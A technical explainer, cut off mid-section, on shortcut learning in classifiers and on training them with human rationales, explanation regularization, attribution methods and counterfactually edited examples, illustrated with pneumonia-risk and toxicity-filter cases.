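# Training classifiers to be right for the right reasons

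## How a classifier can be right for the wrong reasons

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as patients into high and low risk or comments into toxic and acceptable. In machine learning, programmers collect examples, attach the correct category (the label) to each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The result is a decision rule, a function from inputs to labels. No programmer wrote this rule by hand, and usually nobody can tell what it is by inspecting the finished model.

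Training a classifier on labels alone rewards only correct answers, so the model can rely on a feature that happens to accompany the right label. It will then fail when the feature and the label no longer occur together. For about two decades, researchers have tried to prevent this by adding information from people about why a label is correct. Researchers still disagree about how much this helps, and the information costs money to collect.

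### Many rules fit the same labels

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, a star sat at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. To solve this task, the network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location. It learned to use location. When the researchers broke the link between location and category, its accuracy fell to chance.

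Location is a shortcut here, or spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label correct. New pictures from the same source, with stars and moons in their usual corners, are in-distribution data, and the network did very well on them. Pictures from a different source, or with different correlations, are out-of-distribution data. Developers normally split one collection at random into training and test sets, so the test data is in-distribution and a network that relies on the shortcut still passes.

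Labels alone cannot determine whether a classifier learns the shape rule or the location rule. Training searches for a rule h that minimizes the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the output for example xᵢ is from its label yᵢ. If the two rules give the same answer on every picture the source produces, they have the same loss, and more pictures from that source will not separate them. In practice, which rule the classifier learns depends on the design of the model and of the training procedure. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere in an image, could not have used location in this way.

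Two rules can also fit the data equally well. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built images of 5 by 5 pixels. In the first class, the four corners were always the same color and the three middle pixels of the top row were always different colors. Neither was true of the second class, so either rule alone could classify every image correctly. Their network learned the corner rule every time they retrained it from a new random start, and learned the top-row rule only when they penalized it for being sensitive to the corners.

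Most real shortcuts are imperfect, so the labels contain some evidence against them, but it may not be enough to stop a model from using them. A feature that improves the model's guesses even slightly lowers the loss, so training does not discourage the model from using it. *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) argues that standard statistical learning has no concept that separates spurious associations from real ones, and borrows one from the study of causation: a feature is spurious if changing it would not change whether the label applies. For example, a film's genre may predict whether a review is favorable without being what makes it favorable.

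### A pneumonia model and a toxicity filter

Ross and colleagues motivate their work with an example from medicine. A model meant to prioritize pneumonia patients learned that asthma was a sign of low risk, although pneumonia is more dangerous for people with asthma. The records reflected the quality of care as well as the severity of the illness, and patients with asthma had received better care.

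*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the original account of a mid-1990s project to identify low-risk pneumonia patients whom doctors could treat at home. One of the project's systems produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. In this account the models predicted death, whereas Ross and colleagues write of readmission to hospital.

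The rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die was true of the data, and held-out records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. It becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses the score to decide whom to admit, because a patient with asthma might then be sent home without the intensive care that had made the score low. The case also fits the causal definition of a shortcut poorly, since asthma did lower deaths in those records by leading to intensive care. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still decided not to use them, because they knew how to fix the asthma problem but could not see what else the networks had learned.

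In text, the problem often starts with the name of a group. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes work at Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, on a model that scores comments for toxicity. The team had 127,820 labeled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and early versions of the model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the same share of the training set was toxic, a comment containing "gay" had a better than even chance of being toxic, compared with roughly one in ten for comments in general. A model could therefore predict the training labels better by raising its score for comments that contain the word.

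To check this diagnosis, the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, presumed harmless, that contained the over-represented identity terms. On template sentences about many different groups, the model's score (on the same 0.5-to-1 scale) rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while its score on ordinary comments barely moved. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages instead did not help, giving a template score of 0.946. The imbalance in the data was therefore at least a large part of the cause.

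Commercial filters have had the same weakness. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with about five million queries in 2024 and found that they frequently relied on identity terms to predict hate speech. On one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's general text service flagged 385. Some of these errors depend on the threshold, the score above which an operator treats a text as hateful. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) ran Jigsaw's Perspective service on machine-written texts about gay people and got 87 correct flags and 508 false ones, but the problem disappeared under the thresholds used in the study it replicated.

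Newer classifiers built on large language models look better on this fault. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four of them on sentences identical except for the group they named, and found that differences between groups in false alarms had largely disappeared. But two of the models still missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, although all four models scored above 95% overall.

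### What counts as a right reason

Ross and colleagues call a model right for the right reasons if its decision rules hold up on new data and also "conform to domain experts' knowledge". A model can meet either condition without the other.

A rule may generalize even if no expert would have proposed it. In the data with colored corners, someone who knew only about the top row would reject a sound model that used the corners. Experts can't always tell whether a rule is sound. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to the old pneumonia data, it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death. They suspected that early and aggressive care was again the reason, but left the question to further investigation.

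A classifier's rule can match the reasons people give and still fail. People asked why a post is hateful often point to a slur. A classifier that looks for slurs relies on the same evidence, but it flags people who use a reclaimed slur about themselves and misses hatred expressed in polite words. Hartmann and colleagues found both kinds of error. On ToxiGen, a set of largely machine-written hate speech that avoids slurs, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

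Training on human reasons is meant to produce the second condition, agreement with people, in the hope that generalization will follow. The human reasons are recorded as rationales. A rationale is the part of an input, usually words or pixels, that a person marked as the reason for the label. The model's counterpart to a rationale comes from an attribution method, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One such method computes how much the output would change if each part changed slightly. Another repeatedly hides parts of the input and records how the output changes.

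An explanation is plausible if it matches the reason people would give, and faithful if it reflects what the model actually relied on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the two. If developers train a text generator on human explanations and attach it to a classifier, its output will sound convincing but may have nothing to do with the classifier's decision. For the early toxicity model, a faithful explanation of the verdict on "I am a gay man" would have highlighted "gay", and it would have been implausible because the model relied on a bad reason.

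The language models that Wang and Song tested also wrote explanations for their decisions. A model might pass a hateful sentence containing the phrase "women like you" on the grounds that it targeted one individual, but flag the same sentence about trans people on the grounds that it attacked a group. Each explanation is plausible by itself, and only comparing them shows that the name of the group changed the decision.

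Faithfulness also matters for training. Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behavior, then forcing them to match expert knowledge should make the behavior match it too. If the attribution method is unfaithful, training could improve the explanation without changing the rule the model uses.

### From annotator rationales to supervision on reasons

Training text classifiers on rationales goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko's *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007). They wanted to learn from fewer labeled examples, not to improve robustness. They saw rationales as a way to help with the "credit assignment" problem, in which the learner has to work out which of a long document's thousands of features were responsible for its single-bit label.

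One member of a three-person team highlighted phrases that supported the verdict in each of 1,800 film reviews, averaging between eight and nine phrases per review. The team then made several copies of each review, deleting one highlighted phrase from each copy. They used a support vector machine, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, and required it to be less sure about each copy than about the original. For a favorable review x and its copy v, the requirement is w·x − w·v ≥ μ, where w is the list of weights and μ is the size of the gap. Accuracy on 200 other reviews from the same collection rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. With highlights for only half of the training reviews, it still reached 91.7%.

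Those results are in-distribution, so they do not show whether the classifier would have done better on reviews from elsewhere. In a side experiment in the paper, training on the highlighted phrases alone gave worse results than training on the reviews with those phrases removed. The unmarked text evidently held a good deal of useful signal, but a test on the same collection cannot show how much of it was legitimate evidence and how much was shortcut.

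Marking words is still the most direct way to supervise a classifier's reasons. Annotators highlight words in each example, or experts draw up one list of relevant or irrelevant words for the whole task. The best-known way to use these marks, which Ross and colleagues introduced for neural networks, penalizes the model when its attributions disagree with them.

Rewritten examples provide the same kind of information without any marking. Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to edit a review just enough to reverse its verdict. The two versions share a genre, a plot and most of their words, so whatever differs between them is a good candidate for the reason behind the verdict. Features that stay the same no longer predict the label. Training data that includes such edits is called counterfactually augmented data.

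A third option is to label concepts. Annotators record both the final label and the intermediate judgments that lead to it, such as whether a post refers to a protected group and whether it demeans that group or quotes someone else who does. A concept bottleneck model first predicts these concepts, then predicts the label from them alone.

### Three kinds of robustness test

An ordinary held-out test cannot detect a shortcut that holds throughout the collection, so claims of robustness need other evidence. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) sorts the available tests for text classifiers into three kinds.

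The simplest way to detect a shortcut is to train a classifier on one dataset and measure its accuracy on another dataset for the same task. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. This test can miss a shortcut because the second dataset may contain it too. If "gay" appears mostly in abuse on two websites, an abuse filter that relies on the word and is trained on one site will still be accurate on the other.

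Contrast sets test for the shortcut more directly. People edit real test examples slightly, usually so that the correct label changes, and the model gets credit only if it answers the original and all of its edited versions correctly. Joshi and colleagues use the term "contrast consistency" for the share of examples that pass. For strong models, this stricter score may add little to the separate accuracies on originals and edits. Wang and Song found that the share of pairs with both answers right was within 0.008 of the product of those two accuracies.

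Functional tests replace real text with short cases, mostly built from templates, that each probe one ability, such as handling negation or typing errors. The template sentences that Dixon and colleagues used to compare identity terms were an early version. HateCheck, the suite that Wang and Song used, has 3,728 cases in 29 categories. Such tests give more control than real text but are less realistic, and the mix of cases can mislead. HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some of the groups it covers, and Wang and Song traced the apparent differences in false alarms between groups to those sentences.

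## Penalizing explanations that disagree with human rationales

Explanation regularization trains a model both to match the labels and to produce attributions that agree with human rationales. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, uses the term for training a model jointly to predict correctly and to explain its predictions well. People supply rationales only for training examples, so the finished classifier can label an ordinary input without one.

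### A second term in the loss

Joshi and colleagues give a general form that covers most of these methods:

L = L_task + λ · Φ(s, r)

L_task is the ordinary loss on the labels, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. The list r is the human rationale, with a 1 for every word a person marked and a 0 for every other word. The list s contains an attribution method's scores for the same words. Φ measures how much s and r differ, and λ sets the weight of that difference.

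At every training step, the program runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the task loss. It then computes attributions for the same examples, adds a penalty for disagreement with the rationales, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the total. This works only if the attributions change smoothly with the parameters, and they must also be quick to compute because each step needs new ones. LIME, a popular attribution method that fits a simple model to many altered copies of an input, is too slow. When Ross and colleagues timed it on a laptop, it took 2.59 seconds to explain one newsgroup post, while a gradient took about half a millisecond.

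Their own loss, from 2017, is built on that gradient:

L(θ, X, y, A) = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The index n runs over the training examples, j over the features, and k over the classes. X holds all the inputs, and xₙⱼ is the value of feature j in example n. The label yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the model's predicted probability for that class. θ is the list of the model's parameters, and θᵢ is one of them. A holds the human annotations, with Aₙⱼ equal to 1 if feature j should not matter in example n and 0 otherwise. A therefore marks the features that a rationale would leave out. The developer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

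The first sum is cross-entropy, and the last is a standard penalty on large parameters. The middle sum, which is new, penalizes any sensitivity to a feature that a person has ruled out. The symbol ∂/∂xₙⱼ means the rate at which the quantity after it changes when feature j changes slightly and everything else stays fixed.

The loss does not reward large gradients on relevant features. Ross and colleagues point out that a good model often has small ones, because when it assigns an answer a high probability, a slight change to the input hardly changes that probability. The gradient on an irrelevant feature should be zero, but no one knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant feature should be. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) note that many later methods also penalize only irrelevant features, since the importance of a relevant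 one has no upper limit.

Developers do not have to annotate every example. If a row of A contains only zeros, the middle term disappears for that example and only the label counts. If a row contains only ones, the penalty discourages sensitivity to every feature, which can help a model generalize but carries no information about reasons. Ross and colleagues prefer penalizing ruled-out features to deleting them because human marks can be wrong, and the model can still use a penalized feature.

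λ₁ is hard to choose. Developers normally try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the shortcut, a model that uses it will score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two sums are about the same size. In their test, missing that balance by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger λ₁ the penalty outweighed the labels and the model's accuracy fell to chance. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, instead tried weights of 0.6, 1 and 1.4 and chose among them by task loss on in-distribution data.

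### Two classifiers with the same task loss

A toxicity classifier with two features illustrates what the penalty does. Feature x₁ is 1 if a post contains an abusive phrase and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if it contains an identity term such as "gay" and 0 if not. The classifier computes the log-odds of toxicity, z = −1 + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and converts them into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose every toxic post in the training data contains both features and every harmless post contains neither.

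With weights (2, 2) or (4, 0), the toxic posts get log-odds of 3 and the harmless posts get −1. The two classifiers therefore have the same task loss and differ only on posts that are not in the training data.

| Post contains | p with weights (2, 2) | p with weights (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Neither feature | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Only the identity term | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Only the abusive phrase | 0.73 | 0.95 |

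The first classifier would flag "I am a gay man". Ordinary training slightly favors it, because the λ₂ term penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is 8 for (2, 2) and 16 for (4, 0). Ross describes a similar case, a two-feature dataset with one class in the upper right quarter of a graph and the other in the lower left. A horizontal or vertical boundary could separate the classes perfectly, but the network learned a diagonal one that used both features.

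Suppose an annotator marks the identity term as irrelevant. With two classes, the penalty squares the gradient of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to feature 2. The derivative with respect to z is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, and z changes by w₂ for each unit of feature 2, so the penalized gradient is (1 − 2p)w₂. On a toxic post, this gradient is about −1.81 for the first classifier, which gives a penalty of 3.28 before weighting by λ₁. The second classifier has w₂ = 0, so its penalty is 0. Even with λ₁ = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.033 to the first classifier's loss on that post. The λ₂ term is smaller for the first classifier, but only by 0.0008 at the λ₂ of 0.0001 that Ross and colleagues used.

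The factor 1 − 2p is zero at p = 0.5, so on a post where the classifier is undecided, the identity term can have any weight without adding to the penalty, even though these are the posts whose classification it could decide. In this linear classifier, other posts would still push w₂ down, because w₂ is the same for every post. A deep network can respond to a word differently in different contexts, so it has less of this protection.

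Penalizing the gradient of the probability itself would have the opposite weakness. That gradient is p(1 − p)w₂, which is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero on confident answers. For the toxic post it is 0.09, and its square is about 400 times smaller than 3.28. Ross and colleagues report that log-probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing them over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class.

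### Attributions cheap enough for training

The input gradient is ∂f/∂xⱼ, where f is the model's output for the class in question. A neural text classifier represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, so the gradient for a word is also a list of numbers, which developers combine into a single score.

Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the input value, giving xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ. If f is the log-odds and the weights are (2, 2), the input gradient for the identity term is 2 in every post, even those without the term. Input times gradient is 2 where the term occurs and 0 elsewhere. Ross and colleagues found that plain gradients in newsgroup posts also identified words that were absent from a post but would have changed the prediction if added.

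Two other attributions come from inside a transformer, the type of network used in BERT and most later language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer every position in the text takes a weighted average of information from all positions. These attention weights are never negative and add up to one. Many classifiers base their prediction on the output at a special marker at the start of the text. One of the two attributions is top-layer attention, the weight this marker gives each word in the last layer, averaged over the layer's parallel attention calculations.

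Attention rollout combines the attention weights from all layers. For each layer, it computes 0.5W + 0.5I, where W is the layer's matrix of attention weights and the identity matrix I represents the information that each position carries over unchanged from the layer below. It then multiplies these matrices together, from the top layer to the bottom, and takes the row that belongs to the marker.

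Ferreira and colleagues call top-layer attention local, because it describes a single layer, and call rollout and input times gradient global, because they cover the whole model. Suppose a model has two layers. In the lower layer, the abusive phrase's position attends only to the identity term, and the marker attends only to itself. In the upper layer, the marker attends only to the abusive phrase. Top-layer attention is then 1 for the phrase and 0 for the identity term, while rollout gives 0.25 to each and 0.5 to the marker. If the human rationale is the abusive phrase, the top-layer scores match it perfectly, so a model can satisfy the penalty without changing its reasons.

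The choice also affects which parts of the model the penalty changes. Rollout scores are computed from the attention weights of every layer, so a penalty on them acts directly on all of those weights. A penalty on top-layer attention affects the lower layers only through the representations they pass upward.

Attention is nevertheless a common choice. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes recent work on learning from rationales as attention regularization on BERT-like models, and adds that nobody had yet compared the approaches systematically across a wider range of tasks. The attribution method also affects measured agreement with human rationales. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), two methods ranked the models in the same order but gave different absolute scores. The paper warns that closer agreement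 does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

### What counts as agreement

The criterion Φ determines what the model must do to satisfy the penalty. Attention weights add up to one, so Ferreira and colleagues divide the rationale by the number of marked words. If a person marked the first two words of a four-word text, the target is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The table compares four criteria on two possible sets of attention scores, where n is the number of words and t indexes them.

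| Criterion | Formula | Scores (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | Scores (0.8, 0.05, 0.1, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (1/n) Σₜ (sₜ − rₜ)² | 0.030 | 0.076 |
| Absolute error | (1/n) Σₜ abs(sₜ − rₜ) | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| KL divergence | (1/n) Σₜ rₜ log(rₜ/sₜ) | 0.092 | 0.229 |
| Order loss | Σ over marked words of (min(sₜ/m − 1, 0))², where m is the highest score of any unmarked word | 0 | 0.25 |

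Squared and absolute error both penalize any difference between the scores and the target. Squared error penalizes a few large misses more than many small ones with the same total, while absolute error penalizes them equally. If every marked word has the same target, both treat the marked words as equally important. *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) includes an example film review whose rationale contains the phrase "miserable pacing and stray plot threads", so "and" would have to count as much as "miserable".

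KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, has the same ideal target but penalizes misses differently. Unmarked words drop out of the formula because their rₜ is zero, and the penalty grows without limit as the score of a marked word approaches zero. This works for attention because the scores must add up to one, so a higher score for one word leaves less for the others. Without that constraint, the model could avoid the penalty by giving every word a high score. Joshi and colleagues also list binary cross-entropy as a criterion, but the form they print differs from KL divergence only by an amount the model cannot affect.

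Order loss is the most lenient. It requires only that every marked word score at least as high as the highest-scoring unmarked word. The first set of scores meets this requirement, so its loss is zero. Joshi and colleagues recommend order loss for noisy rationales, in which some of the marked words do not matter. Even so, a single high-scoring unmarked word raises the score that every word in the marked phrase must reach, including "and".

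All of these criteria have difficulty with harmless posts. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) uses HateXplain, a collection of posts with human rationales for hate speech, in which posts labeled normal have no rationale. For such a post, order loss has no marked words to add up, and dividing by the number of marked words means dividing by zero. Squared error with a target of all zeros would push the model to respond to none of the words. A mask like the one in Ross and colleagues' loss avoids the problem, because an annotator can mark "gay" as irrelevant in "I am a gay man" without marking anything as relevant.

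### Marks on single examples and lists of words

When annotators mark examples one at a time, every word they leave unmarked counts as unimportant. These rationales fit the text closely, but each additional example requires more annotation work.

With a single word list for the whole task, a program marks the listed words wherever they occur. The words may be relevant, such as terms of praise and complaint in film reviews, or irrelevant, such as identity terms in toxicity detection. Joshi and colleagues note that these lists are less tailored to the data but may give the model a more general signal.

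A list of irrelevant identity terms penalizes the model for responding to a listed word wherever it appears. The word "gay" has no bearing on toxicity in "I am a gay man", but a post calling for violence against gay people is hateful partly because of the group it names. Ross and colleagues gave A a separate row for each example because many features matter only in particular examples.

Programs can mark images too. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used photographs of skin lesions in which about half of the harmless lesions, and none of the cancers, appeared next to a colored patch. They marked the patches automatically by dividing each photograph into segments and selecting those whose color differed substantially from that of a typical white person's skin. This saves labor, but it builds an assumption about patients' skin color into the rationales. The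 researchers warn that wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong and biased model.

Annotators may also provide rationales for only part of the training set. For the remaining examples, Du and colleagues penalize the total size of the attributions, so that the model has to rely on a few words. This makes the explanations simpler, but it doesn't favor an abusive phrase over an identity term.

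### Replacing the gradient

Rieger and colleagues use contextual decomposition, which splits the model's output g(x) into β, the contribution of a chosen group of features, and γ, the contribution of everything else. In the two-feature classifier with weights (2, 2), the log-odds of 3 for a toxic post split into β = 2 for the identity term and γ = 1 for the rest. A deep network needs a separate split at every layer. The penalty is the absolute difference between β, converted to a probability, and a target the developer sets.

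Because β can describe a group of features, developers can control combinations as well as single features. For images of digits, Rieger and colleagues set the target for individual pixels to zero, because a single pixel can reveal a digit's color but not its shape, which requires a group of pixels.

They also used the method to make a feature more important, which Ross and colleagues had avoided. On records of criminal defendants, they trained a model to rely more on race and its interactions with other features, so that it could learn how those features differ between groups. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share that the model recommended for jail fell from 47% to 39% for Black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. Hiding race from the model had reduced the share for Black defendants only to 44%. These figures are averages of five runs, and the results for Black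 defendants varied between runs by about four percentage points with the penalty and two with race hidden, so the size of the advantage over hiding race is uncertain.

Contextual decomposition also uses less memory than gradient penalties in some settings. Minimizing a gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed. Contextual decomposition computes its scores during the model's ordinary forward pass and adds only a small, constant amount of memory.

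In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) base the penalty on an influence function, which estimates how the learned parameters would shift if a training example changed slightly. Its full form is H⁻¹∇ₓ∇_θL, where ∇ₓ∇_θL measures how the loss gradient with respect to the parameters changes with each input feature, and H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the loss. They replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix because they care mainly about which changes to the example would move the parameters most. They then multiply by the input gradient and penalize the square of the product on marked features. On one set of digit images, training took nine minutes with this penalty and seven with the gradient penalty.

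Their feedback mask has three values: 1 for features the model should avoid, −1 for features it should favor, and 0 for the rest. But the loss as printed squares the mask, so −1 and 1 produce the same penalty. The experiments on images with colored corners used only 0 and 1.

### Deleting and changing words

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a word is either present or absent. Suppose the two-feature classifier used 2(3x₂² − 2x₂³) in place of 2x₂. The new expression is still 0 without the identity term and 2 with it, so every probability in the earlier table for weights (2, 2) stays the same. But its gradient is zero at both values of x₂, so the gradient penalty is zero on every possible post.

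Heo and colleagues found a milder version of this when they trained a small network on two-dimensional data. At the training points, the decision boundary ran parallel to the irrelevant feature's axis, as the penalty required, but elsewhere it curved. It became straight only when they added a strong penalty on all the parameters, which smooths the whole model and can reduce accuracy.

They propose changing the irrelevant features during training and requiring the model to keep giving the correct answer:

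L = ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε⊙m), y)

Here ℓ is the task loss and m is a mask with a 1 for each irrelevant feature. The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication, so the change ε affects only those features. The maximum is over all changes whose entries are no larger than κ in size, and α weights the second term. In practice, a program searches for a damaging change or, for small networks, calculates a bound that covers every allowed change. The search gets harder as the number of irrelevant features grows, so Heo and colleagues also combine this loss with the gradient penalty.

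Du and colleagues measure a word's contribution by deleting it, usually along with its neighbors so that the remaining text is less unusual for the model. In the two-feature example, deleting the identity term from a toxic post lowers the probability of toxicity by 0.22 with weights (2, 2) and does not change it with weights (4, 0). Their loss penalizes the absolute contribution of every word outside the rationale. Another term deletes the rationale itself and rewards a large change in the probability of the original label. With the abusive phrase as the rationale, that change is 0.22 with weights (2, 2) and 0.68 with weights (4, 0). Zaidan and colleagues used a similar idea in their support vector machine, which had to classify a review with less confidence after a highlighted phrase was removed.

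Resck and colleagues leave attributions out of the loss because they do not want to train the model to manipulate its explainer. They feed the model the rationale as if it were a complete text, along with random selections of words from the same example, and reward it for giving the correct class a higher score on the rationale than on the random selections. If the rationale is the abusive phrase and a random selection is the identity term, a model with weights (2, 2) scores them equally, and one with weights (4, 0) strongly favors the phrase. But short fragments are unlike the texts the classifier will later receive, so Resck and colleagues expect accuracy on ordinary test data to fall as this loss term is weighted more heavily. They train models with a range of weights on the loss term and let the developer choose a compromise.

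### Extracting a rationale before classifying

A classifier trained with any of these penalties still reads the entire input. In a select-then-predict model, by contrast, one network, the extractor, scores the words and keeps a fixed percentage of them. A second network classifies the text from only those words, so it cannot use the rest. The extractor can be trained directly on human rationales to label each word as relevant or irrelevant.

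*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) describes drawbacks of this design. Such models are generally less accurate because they classify from only part of the text. They are also difficult to train because the extractor either keeps or drops each word, so a slight change to its scores usually leaves the selection unchanged and gives gradient descent no direction. Even if the selected words are enough for the prediction, the discarded words might have led to the same answer. The design also doesn't exclude shortcuts, since the extractor reads the full text and may select an identity term.

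REFER trains the two networks together and gives the classifier the full text as well as the extracted words. Its loss is

L = L_task + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_plaus

where the α's are weights. The sufficiency loss L_suff grows when the cross-entropy is higher on the extracted words alone than on the full text. In the two-feature example, with the abusive phrase as the extracted rationale of a toxic post, the gap is 0.26 for weights (2, 2) and 0 for weights (4, 0). The comprehensiveness loss L_comp is high if the classifier does almost as well after the extracted words have gone. Removing the abusive phrase raises the cross-entropy by 0.26 for the first classifier and by 1.26 for the second, so this term also favors the second.

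The plausibility loss L_plaus compares the extractor's scores with the human rationale. Because the extractor either selects a word or doesn't, REFER has to estimate the gradient through this step. It nudges the scores in a direction suggested by the loss, checks which selected words change, and uses the difference as the estimate. The plausibility loss trains only the extractor, so the human rationale influences the classifier indirectly, through the words that the extractor selects for the other two losses.

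## Training on rewritten examples and labeled concepts

Developers can put information from people into the training data, either as rewritten examples or as labels for intermediate concepts. This avoids relying on attribution methods, which may misrepresent how a classifier makes its predictions.

### Editing a review until its label flips

Kaushik and colleagues recruited editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and assigned two of them to revise each of 2,500 film reviews. The editors had to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, because the original label still applied or the text was spam. They then picked one accepted revision at random for each review, which left 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews.

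One unfavorable review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. The researchers found eight common kinds of edit:

| Kind of edit | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Recasting a fact as a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | a realistic view | a "realistic" view, with "who are they kidding?" added |
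| Inserting a modifier | "landscape and setting" | "predictable landscape and setting" |
| Replacing modifiers | "thoroughly captivating" | "thoroughly mind numbing" |
| Inserting a phrase | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| Adding a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Changing the perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
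| Changing the rating | 3 stars | 8 stars |

Several of these edits keep the words of praise. A classifier that counts those words would give "is fantastic" and "is supposed to be fantastic" the same score, so it could not fit both labels.

Two editors often changed different parts of the same review. On average, both editors changed only 25.5% of the positions that either one changed, and this share fell from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest. A revision therefore shows one set of changes that is enough to reverse the verdict, but not every reason for the original verdict.

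Pairing each review with its revision removes the link between genre and verdict because editors reverse the verdict but leave the genre alone. Linear classifiers trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of an unfavorable review and "romantic" as a sign of a favorable one. If 100 original reviews contain "horror" and 70 of them are unfavorable, then their revisions also contain "horror", but 70 of those are favorable. In the combined data the word appears in 100 favorable and 100 unfavorable reviews, so it no longer helps to predict the verdict. A classifier trained on the revisions alone would learn to treat "horror" as a sign of a favorable review and "romantic" as a sign of an unfavorable one.

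The same cancellation applies to any word that editors leave unchanged, including shortcuts nobody has noticed, whereas an annotator who marks irrelevant words has to recognize them first. But the cancellation works only if the model treats originals and revisions alike. A model that could tell them apart could still associate "horror" with unfavorable originals and favorable revisions. Kaushik and colleagues considered this possibility and trained BERT to distinguish originals from revisions. It succeeded 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the revisions carry recognizable traces of editing.

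They also applied the protocol to natural language inference, in which a classifier labels whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Classifiers can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Some editors therefore changed only the premise, so that the same hypothesis appeared with all three labels, and others changed only the hypothesis. Separate workers checked the new labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

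### Using the link between the two versions

The simplest way to use the pairs is to mix them into the training set and train as usual, as Kaushik and colleagues did. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this can make a classifier rely too heavily on the edited words. They consider a text with one edited feature, x_r, and one unchanged feature, x_c. The classifier computes the probability σ(w_r x_r + w_c x_c), where σ converts log-odds into a probability.

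For example, let x_r be 1 in a favorable original and −1 in its unfavorable revision, and let x_c be 1 in both. With w_r = 2 and w_c = 0, the total cross-entropy for the pair is 0.25. Raising w_c to 2 improves the prediction for the original but makes the one for the revision much worse, and the total rises to 0.71. Training on the pair therefore pushes w_c toward zero.

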